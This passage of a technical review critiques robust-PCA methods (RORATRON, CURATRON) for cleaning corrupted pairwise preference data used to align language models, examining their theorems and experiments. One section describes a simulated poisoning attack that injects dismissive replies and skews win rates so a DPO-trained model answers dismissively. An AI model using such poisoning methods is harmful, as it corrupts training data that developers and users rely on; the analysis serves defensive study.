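RORATRON's guarantee assumes many independent votes on every pair of responses. Most public preference datasets have two responses per prompt and one label for the pair, so there is no table of comparisons to repair. Even when a prompt has several responses, a handful of votes per pair gives infinite or very noisy log-odds, and some pairs may have no votes at all. CURATRON, the version for missing pairs, fills the gaps before removing corruption, so a false comparison can distort the filled entries. Its guarantee, Theorem 2, covers only corruptions so small that they can't reverse any comparison once there are many responses.

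### What current preference datasets contain

A preference record usually contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. Sometimes nobody has compared the two responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes 200,000 prompts for which the preferred response always comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of another 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs are labeled the same way, and a language model judged the other half.

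Human labels are often single votes too. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of the MultiPref dataset's four annotations per pair to imitate typical data collection. A single vote is weak evidence even of the voter's own preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. Someone who picks a given response with probability 0.8 each time would repeat their choice at the same 68% rate.

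Some datasets have more votes per pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments on each of about 40,000 pairs and kept the three that agreed most. This filter removes careless answers, but it can also turn a three-to-two split into a unanimous vote, so the remaining votes no longer estimate P_ij. *HPSv3* (2025) reports 9 to 19 annotators for each pair of images.

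Repeated votes on an isolated pair can't reveal a reversal, because some pair of scores fits any log-odds. Extra rejected responses don't necessarily help. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) averages 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected responses per prompt, and pairs accepted responses only with rejected ones. When a prompt has only one accepted response, its comparisons contain no closed loop, so some set of scores fits them perfectly whatever their log-odds.

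Comparing every pair is expensive for people. *HelpSteer* (2023) gives the quadratic growth in comparisons as a reason for collecting ratings instead. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), model judges covered 5,250 pairs, or 105 for each of 50 instructions, while the human study covered only 750. Nguyen and colleagues found no public dataset in which several judges had compared the responses to each prompt, so they built their preference matrices from ratings. A few datasets come closer to what their method needs:

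- Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, generated 65 responses per prompt, which would have made 2,080 pairs. They kept five varied responses and had at least five language models judge all ten pairs, in both orders.
- PersonalLLM has about eight responses per prompt, each scored by ten reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts these scores into ten votes on every pair.
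- *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 25 human votes on each of ten response pairs for 50 prompts. Ten pairs make a complete table only if they involve just five responses.

Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena also collect many votes per pair of models, but the votes come from different prompts. Their tables can therefore rank models but not the responses to a single prompt.

Votes from model judges are also far from independent. In a test by Jin and colleagues, the five open models agreed with one another on about 92% of comparisons on average, while three human annotators agreed on about 78%. Whenever five judges split, at least four of the ten pairs of judges disagree, so the five models must have been unanimous on at least about 80% of comparisons.

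### Unanimous votes and infinite log-odds

If one response wins every vote in a pair, its vote share is 1 and its log-odds are infinite. With one vote per pair, this happens to every entry. In the running example, with ten votes per pair, an average of about three of the ten comparisons would be infinite. With a hundred votes per pair, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one would be infinite. The published algorithms take the log-odds of the raw vote share and have no step to prevent this.

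A common remedy is to add half a vote to each side. If response i wins w of K votes, the smoothed log-odds are

log((w + ½) / (K − w + ½)).

A single vote gives log(1.5/0.5) = log 3 ≈ 1.10 if i wins and −1.10 if it loses. These values are finite, but their size does not measure how large the lead is.

| True lead of i over j | Average smoothed log-odds from one vote | Standard deviation | Chance of the wrong sign |
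|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 2% |

Sampling noise makes up about half of the expected sum of squared entries for the five responses in the running example. It makes up about 97% for the 15 travel blog posts, whose scores are much closer together.

With only one vote per pair, robust PCA has little information for identifying corrupted comparisons. Every entry has the same absolute value, and a reversed vote looks exactly like an honest vote for the weaker response. The running example would have one or two such honest votes on average. Even if the better response won every vote, the second pair of singular values would be 0.80, more than the 0.70 produced by reversing the comparison between responses 1 and 2 in the exact matrix.

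Adding votes helps slowly because the largest possible smoothed value for K votes is log(2K + 1). This is 1.95 for three votes and 3.93 for 25, so the smoothed value can't reach a true lead of 4 with fewer than 27 votes.

Another option is to leave out pairs with few votes and let matrix completion fill them in. Gleich and Lim could do this with Netflix ratings because about 35% of film pairs had more than 30 viewers in common. The developer should select pairs by their number of votes, not by the result, because dropping unanimous pairs would discard the most one-sided comparisons, which are the best evidence about large differences in quality.

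### Fitting the votes directly

One-bit matrix completion fits a low-rank matrix M directly to the votes, so it doesn't need the log-odds of vote shares. It chooses M to maximize the log-likelihood of the observed votes. Each vote for i over j adds log g(M_ij), where g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and g(M_ij) is the probability of that vote. This term is finite for every finite M_ij. A limit on the size of M prevents a response that won all its votes from getting an infinite score.

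The approach works with single votes because it pools them across pairs, so it can't help when there are only two responses and one vote. If n responses are about equally good and each pair has one vote, a fitted BTL score has a standard error of roughly 2/√n. That is 0.09 for 500 responses but 0.5 for 15, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the travel posts' scores.

Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, analysed such a fit for skew-symmetric matrices, including ones with cyclic preferences. They limit the nuclear norm of M to C × n. For exact BTL data, C needs to be twice the root-mean-square of the centred scores. If each pair has votes with a probability of about p, which must be at least of order log(n)/n, the mean squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most a constant times

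C / √(pn).

Each response is compared with roughly pn others, so quadrupling that number halves the bound. Lee and Chen also prove that no method can improve on this rate for the whole class of matrices.

For BTL data, fitting the scores directly uses more of the structure than a nuclear-norm fit does. In *One-Bit Matrix Completion for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, Massimino and Davenport simulated evenly spaced scores and found that the direct fit ranked the items considerably better. They also report an error bound for the direct fit that is better by a factor of √n, but it uses a limit on the sum of all the scores, while the nuclear-norm bound uses a limit on each score. For evenly spread scores, the sum grows in proportion to n, which makes the direct fit's bound worse by a factor proportional to √n. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the direct fit than the bounds are.

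These methods treat every vote as an honest draw from the model, which is a serious weakness if an adversary has altered some votes. When all pairs have the same number of votes, the BTL likelihood ranks responses by total votes won. In the running example, reversing the comparison between responses 1 and 5 changes the fitted scores from 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 to 0.51, 0.75, 0, −0.75 and −0.51. Response 2 now ranks first and response 4 last, the same mistakes that the row averages made. A developer could add a sparse corruption term to the likelihood, but with one vote per pair, the fit could treat every honest vote for a weaker response as corruption.

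### Filling the gaps before removing corruption

CURATRON handles missing pairs as follows.

1. Estimate P_ij from the votes for every compared pair, and put 1/2 in the other positions as a placeholder.
2. Take log-odds and give the entries for compared pairs to OptSpace, a matrix completion algorithm, which returns a full matrix.
3. Apply robust PCA to the full matrix.
4. Rank the responses from the low-rank part, as in RORATRON.

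OptSpace starts from the leading singular vectors of the incomplete matrix and adjusts them to reduce the squared error on the observed entries. Keshavan, Montanari and Oh (2009) state in *Matrix Completion from Noisy Entries* that OptSpace needs roughly nr × max(r, log n) random entries for a matrix of rank r. The method has no separate term for corrupted entries, so a false comparison influences the fit like any other.

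In the running example, the adversary has reversed the comparison between responses 1 and 5, and nobody has compared responses 2 and 4.

| Comparison | True log-odds | Observed | After rank-two completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 against 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 against 5 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 against 4 | 2 | missing | −2 |
| 2 against 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 against 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

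The rank-two equation for these four responses is 1 × 1 − 3 × 3 + (−4) × M_24 = 0, so M_24 must be −2. The completed matrix has two reversed comparisons, one of which the adversary never touched. It also has rank exactly two, which is supposed to indicate clean data.

The same difficulty arises with any number of responses. OptSpace returns a matrix of the requested rank, which the proof of Theorem 2 sets to two. Because this matrix already has low rank, Robust PCA can put all of it into L and leave S empty, fully satisfying its own criterion. For step 3 to have any effect, the developer must either restore the observed entries before cleaning or run OptSpace with a higher rank. The published algorithm mentions neither. Restoring the observed entries is only a partial fix, because a single false comparison may already have changed many of the filled-in entries, and those errors need not be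 sparse.

OptSpace tolerates small errors, but its guarantee requires every non-zero singular value of the true matrix to be well above the noise (*Accurate low-rank matrix recovery from a small number of linear measurements*, 2009). The running example does not meet this requirement even when every pair is observed, because the reversal has a larger singular value than the true matrix.

### Doing both at once

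With response 3 included again, nine of the ten comparisons are known. Two of the rank-two equations, those for responses 1, 2, 3, 5 and responses 1, 3, 4, 5, do not use the missing comparison, and both fail. Changing the value for response 1 against response 5 to 4 is the only single correction that satisfies both. The other three equations then give the correct value of 2 for response 2 against response 4. The known comparisons are therefore enough to repair the table, provided that the method searches for the false one before filling the gap.

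Under the full BTL model with exact probabilities, the earlier n/4 argument extends to missing pairs. Suppose each response has at most d corrupted and m missing comparisons. Two different sets of scores must disagree about at least n/2 comparisons of some response. Up to m of these can be missing, and up to 2d can be corrupted under one explanation or the other. Only one set of scores therefore fits if

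2d + m < n/2.

A missing comparison uses up half as much of the error tolerance as a corrupted one because its position is known. With 15 responses, one corrupted comparison per response leaves room for five missing ones. Nguyen and colleagues correctly remark that RORATRON can treat missing pairs as corrupted ones, but this loses the advantage of knowing their positions, and each missing pair would then count towards Theorem 1's very strict corruption limit.

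Robust matrix completion is the name for methods that fill gaps and remove corruption together. PG-RMC, by Cherapanamjeri, Gupta and Jain (2016), in *Nearly-optimal Robust Matrix Completion*, repeats these steps:

1. Subtract the current L from the observed entries, and move every residual above a threshold into S.
2. Move L towards the remaining observed entries, scaling the step up to compensate for the missing ones.
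3. Replace the result with its best approximation of the current rank, and lower the threshold.

When S absorbs the whole residual of a suspicious comparison, that comparison no longer affects L, so the algorithm in effect treats it as missing. As in AltProj, a later pass can clear a comparison that an earlier pass flagged.

The guarantee for PG-RMC allows corruptions of any size in up to a fraction c/(μ²r) of each row and column of the full matrix. It requires at least

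C α μ⁴ r² n (log n)² (log(μ²rσ₁/ε))²

randomly observed entries on average, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of L and ε the permitted error. The algorithm then recovers L to within ε with probability at least 1 − n^(−log(α/2)). The constants c and C are unspecified. With evenly spread scores, μ² is about 2, and even if C, α and the last factor were all 1, the required number would exceed the size of the matrix until there were about 680 responses.

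Other methods make different trade-offs, shown here for rank two without constants.

| Source | Observed entries needed | Corruption allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues | 10% of the matrix | A small constant fraction, at random positions |
| Li (2011) | n(log n)² | A constant fraction, at random positions |
| *Fast Algorithms for Robust PCA via Gradient Descent* (2016) | μ²n log n | A fraction of order 1/μ² in each row, at any positions |
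| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | μ⁴n(log n)², times the accuracy factor | A fraction of order 1/μ² in each row, at any positions |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues criticise the gradient method because its guarantee gets worse when the largest singular value of L is much bigger than the smallest non-zero one. That objection doesn't apply to BTL data, where the two non-zero singular values are equal.

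A more important limitation for preference data is that PG-RMC's guarantee assumes the observed positions are independent of the corrupted ones. An adversary who can see which pairs are up for a vote could violate this assumption by targeting those pairs. The theorem also assumes that uncorrupted entries are exact. *Robust Matrix Completion* (2014) allows noise in every observed entry and does not require all pairs to be equally likely to be compared, which is closer to real voting.

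### What Theorem 2 covers

CURATRON's own guarantee applies to BTL data under three conditions, where Δ is again the smallest gap between two scores and C″, C_Δ and c are unspecified constants:

- The observed entries are a uniformly random set of at least C″ n log n.
- No corruption changes a probability by more than Δ log(n) / (C_Δ n).
- Each compared pair has at least cn⁴/Δ votes.

The ranking error is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − 2/n³. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the number of pairs matches the O(n log n) result for honest votes.

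The second condition rules out the attacks the method is meant to undo. When Δ is small, the better response in the closest pair wins with probability about 1/2 + Δ/4. An adversary must therefore change that probability by more than Δ/4 to reverse the majority, and other pairs need at least as large a change. Since log(n)/n approaches zero as n grows, the permitted change falls below Δ/4 once n is large enough. If C_Δ were 1, this would happen from nine responses onwards.

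For the 15 travel posts, Δ is 0.05 and the limit would be 0.009. Turning even the closest pair into a tie takes a change of 0.0125, and fully reversing the preference between the best and worst posts takes 0.36, about forty times the limit. When the preferred response in each pair cannot change, Copeland ranking of a complete table is correct without cleaning. A developer whose table has missing pairs would still need matrix completion, but not robust PCA.

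The proof covers even fewer cases than the theorem states. It requires the largest singular value of the log-odds corruption to be below Δ log(n) / (C_Δ n), while the theorem has the weaker condition of limiting only the largest change in a probability. Turning the closest pair into a tie takes a log-odds change of Δ. With 15 responses and C_Δ = 1, the proof's limit is 18% of that.

The limit is so strict because CURATRON completes the matrix before cleaning it. A false comparison causes errors in the filled entries, and these errors must be small enough for robust PCA to tolerate as sampling noise. Methods that complete and clean the matrix together have no such limit on the size of a corruption.

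The paper's printed formula for K, the required number of votes per pair, also appears to be missing a square on Δ. The proof chooses K to make the sampling noise no larger than the corruption. Substituting the corruption limit into the paper's lemma on sampling noise gives K of order n⁴/(Δ² log n). For the travel posts, the printed formula with c = 1 gives about a million votes per pair, while the lemma, with its stated constants and C_Δ = 1, gives about 1.1 billion.

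## What the experiments show

The theorems' guarantees don't cover any corruption in tables of 15 or 500 responses, so the evidence for cleaning such tables comes from experiments. Nguyen and colleagues ran four experiments in 2024 and reported that their algorithms removed most or all of the corruption. But three of the four used tables that fitted the BTL model exactly and contained no sampling noise, and none compared robust PCA with another robust method.

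### Synthetic scores for 500 responses

Nguyen and colleagues drew 500 scores from a normal distribution and generated votes from the BTL model. They corrupted each pair with probability d/500 by adding a number between 5 and 10, with a random sign, to its log-odds. They then compared RORATRON with three standard methods:

- Maximum likelihood fits BTL scores to the vote shares.
- Rank Centrality imagines a walk that moves from response to response, favouring winners over losers, and ranks the responses by how often the walk visits them.
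- Borda count ranks each response by its average vote share.

One series of tests varied d with the standard deviation of the scores fixed at 2, and the other varied that standard deviation with d fixed at 100. RORATRON had the lowest average error over five runs in every setting.

With d = 100, a fifth of all pairs are corrupted, but half of the corruptions favour the response that was already better, so the preferred response changes in only about 10% of pairs. Over 499 comparisons, a response's false wins and false losses largely cancel. By a rough calculation for a standard deviation of 2 and plentiful votes, Borda count and Copeland ranking would each order only about 2% of pairs wrongly without any cleaning. RORATRON can therefore improve the ranking by at most about two percentage points at this setting. Nguyen and colleagues did not test Copeland ranking, RORATRON's last step, on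 the corrupted table, so their experiments don't show how much robust PCA adds to it.

The corruptions in the test are also unusually easy to spot, because each changes the log-odds by at least 5. If an adversary reversed random pairs in this dataset, the log-odds would change by 4.5 on average, and about 60% of the changes would be smaller than 5.

It's unclear how much sampling noise the test included, because the paper describes adding the corruption to the true log-odds and doesn't give the number of votes per pair. With 500 scores this widely spread, the worst response would win fewer than one vote in 100,000 against the best. With any realistic number of votes, some pairs would be unanimous, which would make their estimated log-odds infinite. The paper doesn't explain how the experiment handled these pairs.

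### Fifteen responses to one prompt

The second experiment used the 15 travel posts. Six came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts for comparing chatbots, and Nguyen and colleagues collected the other nine from public chatbot sites. The BTL formula turned GPT-4 Turbo's ratings into a preference matrix. (As printed, the formula would favour the lower-rated post, so the code presumably reverses the sign.)

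Nguyen and colleagues deleted some comparisons at random and corrupted others. In the workshop version, they added random numbers between −5 and 5. In the later version, they used random values between 0.269 and 0.731, which are the win rates for score differences of −1 and 1. Both versions describe adding these numbers to the probabilities, but the sums would often fall outside 0 to 1. They presumably added the numbers to the log-odds in the workshop version and replaced the true probabilities with them in the later one.

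The experiments mainly measured matrix error, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the repaired and true preference matrices, divided by the square root of the true matrix's summed squared entries.

| Version | Pairs missing | Pairs corrupted | Matrix error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 45–50% | none | 0 |
| Workshop | none | 35% | about 6% |
| Workshop | 15% | 15% | about 4% |
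| Later | about 40% | none | 0 |
| Later | none | 10% | 0 |
| Later | 10% | 10% | about 1% |
| Later, with 15 artificial responses | 70% | none | 0 |
| Later, with 15 artificial responses | none | 40% | 0 |
| Later, with 15 artificial responses | 20% | 20% | about 2% |

These percentages understate the errors because most of the true matrix's size comes from every entry being near 1/2. For the travel posts, a matrix filled with 1/2, which contains no information about quality, has an error of only 15%. The workshop version's 6% is about 40% of that. The later version's 1% is a good result because it corresponds to a typical error of 0.005 in each probability, and even the closest pair of posts has a win rate of 0.5125, which is 0.0125 away from 1/2.

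Exact recovery at 10% corruption improves on the unrepaired matrix, whose error would be about 9% if each corrupted entry is a new random value.

Recovery from missing comparisons is less surprising. With exact BTL values, adding score differences along chains of comparisons gives every score, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. A random third of the 105 pairs connects all 15 responses about 95% of the time. Without artificial responses, CURATRON needed about 60% of the pairs, so it used the data less efficiently than this simple method would.

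The later version averages results over five preference matrices generated with different random seeds, but Nguyen and colleagues used a single seed for deletion and corruption. The same pairs were therefore probably missing or false in all five runs. If so, the error bars show how results vary with the scores but not with the choice of corrupted pairs, which matters more for judging resistance to attack.

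### Adding artificial bad responses

The last three rows of the table use a technique that Nguyen and colleagues call data augmentation. Before cleaning, the developer adds artificial responses, such as blank or nonsensical text, that are assumed to be worse than all the real ones. The developer assigns their comparisons without any votes, setting the probability that any real response beats an artificial one to 0.731 (log-odds of 1) and treating the artificial responses as tied with one another.

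The enlarged log-odds matrix still has rank two. Let a be a column with 1 for every real response and 0 for every artificial one. Let b be a column with the score s_i for every real response and −1 for every artificial one. The matrix is

baᵀ − abᵀ,

so its entry for i against j is b_i a_j − a_i b_j. This gives the required values:

- For two real responses, the entry is s_i − s_j.
- For a real response against an artificial one, it is 0 − (−1) = 1.
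- For two artificial responses, it is 0.

Adding artificial responses dilutes the corruption. When 40% of the 105 comparisons between real responses are corrupted, 42 are false. Adding 15 artificial responses raises the total to 435 comparisons, so the corrupted share falls to 9.7%. But that total includes 105 comparisons between artificial responses. The recovery conditions limit the corrupted share in a real response's row, which falls on average from 40% to 19%.

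It also lowers the incoherence. With centred scores, a and b are orthogonal, and the squared row length for a real response is

1/15 + s_i² / (‖s‖² + 15).

For the travel posts, ‖s‖² is 0.74, so differences in quality hardly affect the row lengths. The largest squared row length is 0.0767 and the average is 0.0667. Their ratio, μ², is 1.15, compared with about 2.1 for the original matrix.

The artificial rows don't obey the BTL model. The best travel post has a score of 0.95 and the worst has 0.20, yet both lead every artificial response by 1. In the BTL model, those two leads would differ by 0.75.

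Even so, the artificial rows force the real comparisons to follow the BTL model, which probably explains much of the benefit. Each artificial response's column equals a. Any rank-two skew-symmetric matrix containing that column can be written as baᵀ − abᵀ for some b, so its entries for real responses are b_i − b_j, which is the BTL form. For 15 responses, this form has 14 free values, whereas a general rank-two skew-symmetric matrix has 27.

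Adding artificial responses removes the weakness in the earlier example, where one response was far ahead of a tied group and a false comparison left the matrix's rank at two. One artificial response would raise the rank of that corrupted matrix to four. Adding many creates a large penalty for treating the artificial rows as corrupted instead of the false comparison.

The technique adds the assumption that every response has a single score. It adds no evidence about which real response is better, because the artificial comparisons are the same for all of them. A developer who fits scores directly already makes that assumption and doesn't need artificial responses. If the true preferences depart from the BTL model, the artificial rows will push those departures into the corruption part.

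### Why exact recovery was possible at 40% corruption

An adversary who coordinates the false values can make the true scores of 15 responses impossible to determine by corrupting four comparisons per response. At 40% corruption, each response has an average of 5.6 corrupted comparisons. Recovery was still possible because Nguyen and colleagues drew the false values at random, so those values did not support any other set of scores.

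Random errors are easy to find when the data are exact. The three comparisons among any three responses always satisfy the BTL equation for two-step sums if they are all uncorrupted, and almost never do if one is a random false value. Fifteen responses form 455 groups of three, and at 40% corruption about 98 of these groups would contain only uncorrupted comparisons. A developer could use those groups to identify nearly every uncorrupted comparison and then calculate all the scores, without robust PCA or artificial responses.

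Both methods would be much less reliable if the probabilities were estimated from a limited number of votes. With ten votes per pair, the standard error of the log-odds between two similar posts is about 0.6, which is also the typical size of a corruption in the later version's test. Even uncorrupted groups of three would then violate the equation by more than many corruptions do. The experiment had no such sampling noise because it converted one judge's ratings directly into probabilities, as if every pair had infinitely many votes.

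Nguyen and colleagues also used a different solver from the one in the theory. They used an open-source Python library that solves the convex programme of Candès and colleagues, rather than AltProj, and they limited L to rank two and allowed up to 2,500 iterations. The rank limit makes the problem non-convex, so neither the convex guarantee nor AltProj's covers the procedure they tested. In the library's documentation, all six robust PCA runs with a rank limit stopped before converging. Those runs used a photograph and a video, which are far from low rank, so the solver may converge more easily on small BTL tables.

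The choice of solver affects what a developer can learn from S. Because L and S must add up to the observed matrix, any sampling noise that doesn't fit rank two has to go into S, so almost every comparison has a non-zero entry there. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the flagged comparisons to find malicious voters and exclude them. To do this with real votes, a developer would need a threshold to separate corruption from noise, and the experiments don't show where to set it.

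The same library includes a variant with a third part for small errors in every entry. Its documentation includes a test of this variant on a 50 × 50 matrix of rank two, with large corruptions in about a fifth of the entries and random noise of standard deviation 1 in every entry. Limiting the rank to two reduced the summed squared error in L from 1,013 to 896, which is a typical error of 0.6 per entry. The method still separated L from the large corruptions usefully, but it could no longer recover them exactly.

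### Training a language model on repaired rankings

The fourth experiment tested whether cleaning the rankings protects a language model trained on them. Nguyen and colleagues started with the 80 MT-Bench prompts, responses from 34 models, and GPT-4's 1-to-10 rating of each response. They divided the ratings by ten and used the BTL formula to build a preference matrix for each prompt.

They then simulated an attacker who adds five short, dismissive replies to every prompt, such as "You'll need to figure it out on your own." The system gives each new reply a provisional score equal to the average of the existing responses. The attacker makes two changes to the comparisons:

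- Each dismissive reply gets a win rate of 0.70 to 0.73 against a random 45% of the existing responses.
- For 30% of the top responses, the win rate falls to between 0.50 and 0.55 against 35% of the remaining responses, mostly the worst ones.

All 80 corrupted matrices had a rank well above two in log-odds form. Nguyen and colleagues cleaned them with RORATRON and the artificial responses described above, then made training pairs from the original, corrupted and recovered matrices. For each prompt, they used the three top-ranked responses as the chosen ones and paired each with seven of the 21 lowest-ranked responses, which gave about 1,680 pairs per dataset.

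They used DPO to train a compressed seven-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, once on each dataset. With 64 pairs per update, each training run had only about 26 updates. They then tested the models on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Standard error | Average answer length |
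|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 0.44 | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 0.00 | 170 |
| Recovered | 10.84% | 0.53 | 1,718 |

The model trained on corrupted data mostly gave short, dismissive answers, such as "I don't have the patience for this right now." The models trained on the original and recovered data both gave detailed answers of nearly the same average length. This is the only one of the four experiments that tested how corruption affects a trained model, and it shows that a ranking attack on a small dataset can ruin one.

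The recovered data did better than the original by 2.64 percentage points. Successful cleaning can't explain this, because at best it restores the original preferences. The gap is about 3.8 times its standard error, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to account for it. But the standard error doesn't cover differences between training runs, and each dataset had only one run. The random pairing of chosen and rejected responses could also have contributed.

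The dismissive replies themselves could also explain the higher score. Their provisional score is average, so perfect cleaning would put them near the middle of the 39 responses. The 21 lowest-ranked responses start at 19th place, so they would probably include most of the dismissive replies. Unless Nguyen and colleagues removed these replies after cleaning, training on the recovered dataset would teach the model to avoid dismissive answers, which it would not learn from the original dataset. The higher score would then come from the attacker's material and the rule for choosing pairs.

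Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how the model performed before DPO. They expected little improvement from such a small dataset, and without that baseline, readers can't tell whether training on the original data helped.

It's also uncertain whether the attack would have worked against Copeland ranking. The second change still leaves each top response favoured in nearly every altered comparison, so it lowers average win rates but hardly affects Copeland's count of wins. The first change would give a dismissive reply about 25 wins against the 34 existing responses, including its honest wins. If no two responses had the same rating, that would put the reply in roughly 13th place, outside the top three. GPT-4's ratings probably included many ties, which could raise the reply's position. The paper doesn't say which rule was used to rank the corrupted matrices, and it doesn't test Copeland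 ranking without cleaning in this experiment either.

A developer would have simpler defences in this case. GPT-4's ratings produced the original matrices, so the obvious step would be to have GPT-4 rate the new replies too. The experiment demonstrates the pipeline reasonably well, but it is weak evidence that robust PCA is the best way to protect it.

### Replications and later tests

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of these experiments or a test of RORATRON or CURATRON on tables of repeated human votes. Later research on cleaning preference data has mostly used a different format. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, treats a dataset as separate pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. It groups the methods by whether they use a language model as a judge, scores from a reward model, or simple heuristics. Robust PCA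 can't be compared directly with these methods on isolated pairs.

More suitable data is becoming available, at least from model judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) builds preference matrices by asking language models to compare every pair of items repeatedly, for example to choose the funnier of two jokes. It randomises the order of the items and uses four versions of the instructions for each dataset. A researcher could reverse some of the comparisons in such a matrix and measure how well robust PCA recovers the ranking from the full set of votes. Running Copeland ranking and the median of the two-step sums on the same corrupted matrix would show whether robust PCA is worth the extra complexity.

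## When preferences do not fit a rank-two matrix

Nguyen and colleagues built every test matrix from BTL scores, so any departure from rank two came from corruption or sampling noise. Real preferences can depart from rank two even when everyone votes honestly. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or groups with different tastes may vote on the same responses. In both cases robust PCA may discard honest votes. A bias that all the judges share makes the ranking wrong but leaves the rank at two, so robust PCA does not remove it.

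### A cycle of honest preferences

Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with log-odds of 1 (a win rate of 0.73). This can happen when different qualities decide different comparisons, for example if A is clearer than B, B is more accurate than C, and C is more complete than A. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared responses. Here they add up to 3, so no scores can reproduce them exactly.

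With only these three responses, the matrix still has rank two. Robust PCA accepts the cycle, and Copeland ranking gives a three-way tie. The difficulty starts with a fourth response, D, which loses to each of the others with log-odds of 2:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The singular values are 3.46, 3.46, 1.73 and 1.73, so the rank is four. Changing the margins without changing the winners would not reduce it to two. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir, 2021) shows that a rank-two matrix can produce a given pattern of winners only if, for every response, there is no cycle among the responses that beat it or among those it beats. In this example, the three responses that beat D form a cycle.

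The smallest change that restores rank two is to move one of the three comparisons in the cycle from 1 to −2. If that comparison is A against B, A's win rate falls from 0.73 to 0.12 and the ranking becomes B, C, A, D. Changing one of the other two comparisons instead puts A or C first. A method that makes the smallest change would therefore label an uncorrupted comparison as corrupt and choose the winner arbitrarily.

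AltProj can go wrong in another way if it starts at rank two with the practical setting β = 1/√n. Its first threshold is then 1.73, which moves all three of D's comparisons into S because they are the largest entries. The remaining matrix contains only the cycle and has rank two, so AltProj keeps the cycle and marks D's three comparisons as corrupt, even though nobody would dispute them.

An attacker could also have produced this table. If B really beat A with log-odds of 2, and the attacker changed the result to a win for A with log-odds of 1, every entry would be the same. Only information from outside the table could show which explanation is right.

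Nguyen and colleagues add artificial bad responses before cleaning, which makes the method more sensitive to cycles. Like D, each one pushes the real comparisons towards the BTL form, so robust PCA can no longer fit even a cycle of three responses.

### How often preferences form cycles

Competitive games give the clearest evidence that whether preferences fit a rank-two matrix depends on the domain. Lee and Chen trained the BTL model and their skew-symmetric model, which allows cycles, on professional matches and tested how well each predicted the winners of held-out matches. For the strategy game StarCraft II, with 1,958 players, their model was correct 76.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the BTL model. For men's tennis, with 723 players, the BTL model was slightly better, at 65.8% compared with 65.2%. Lee and Chen suggest the results differ because StarCraft players can choose among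 units and strategies that counter one another, while opponents quickly exploit any weakness in a professional tennis player.

In the fitted StarCraft matrix, 70% of all groups of three players violated the transitivity condition that Lee and Chen use. This is not the share of cycles, because a group also violates the condition if some player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker one. Rank-two preferences can violate the condition without any cycle, because they allow some comparisons to be more decisive than others.

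*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements for judgments of language-model responses. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each compared three chatbots' responses to the same instruction, for several sets of chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive for 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison. If GPT-4-Turbo's rates applied to 15 responses to one prompt, roughly 18 to 38 of the 455 groups of three would be non-transitive.

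*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found fewer violations with GPT-4o than with the smaller, weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But asking a judge to reason before answering produced more violations in pairwise ranking, even though it made the judge more accurate. Less consistent judgments are therefore not always worse. *ELSPR* (2025) nevertheless treats inconsistencies as noise and removes them from the data used to train judges.

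Some cycles are only sampling noise. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people each rank n responses, the probability that their majority votes contain a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. In one version of the theorem, each person's ranking is drawn from the Luce model, whose pairwise probabilities follow the BTL formula exactly. The underlying log-odds matrix then has rank two and no cycles, so the cycles in the majority votes come from asking a small, fixed number of people.

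*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether noise alone can explain the inconsistencies by comparing the choices of seven open-weight models with choices simulated from a single noisy ordering. The models' choices were significantly more inconsistent in nearly every case, including when the prompt wording and option order were fixed. In one cycle, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The results are strong evidence against the BTL model but weaker evidence against rank two in general, because the test also counts violations that are not cycles.

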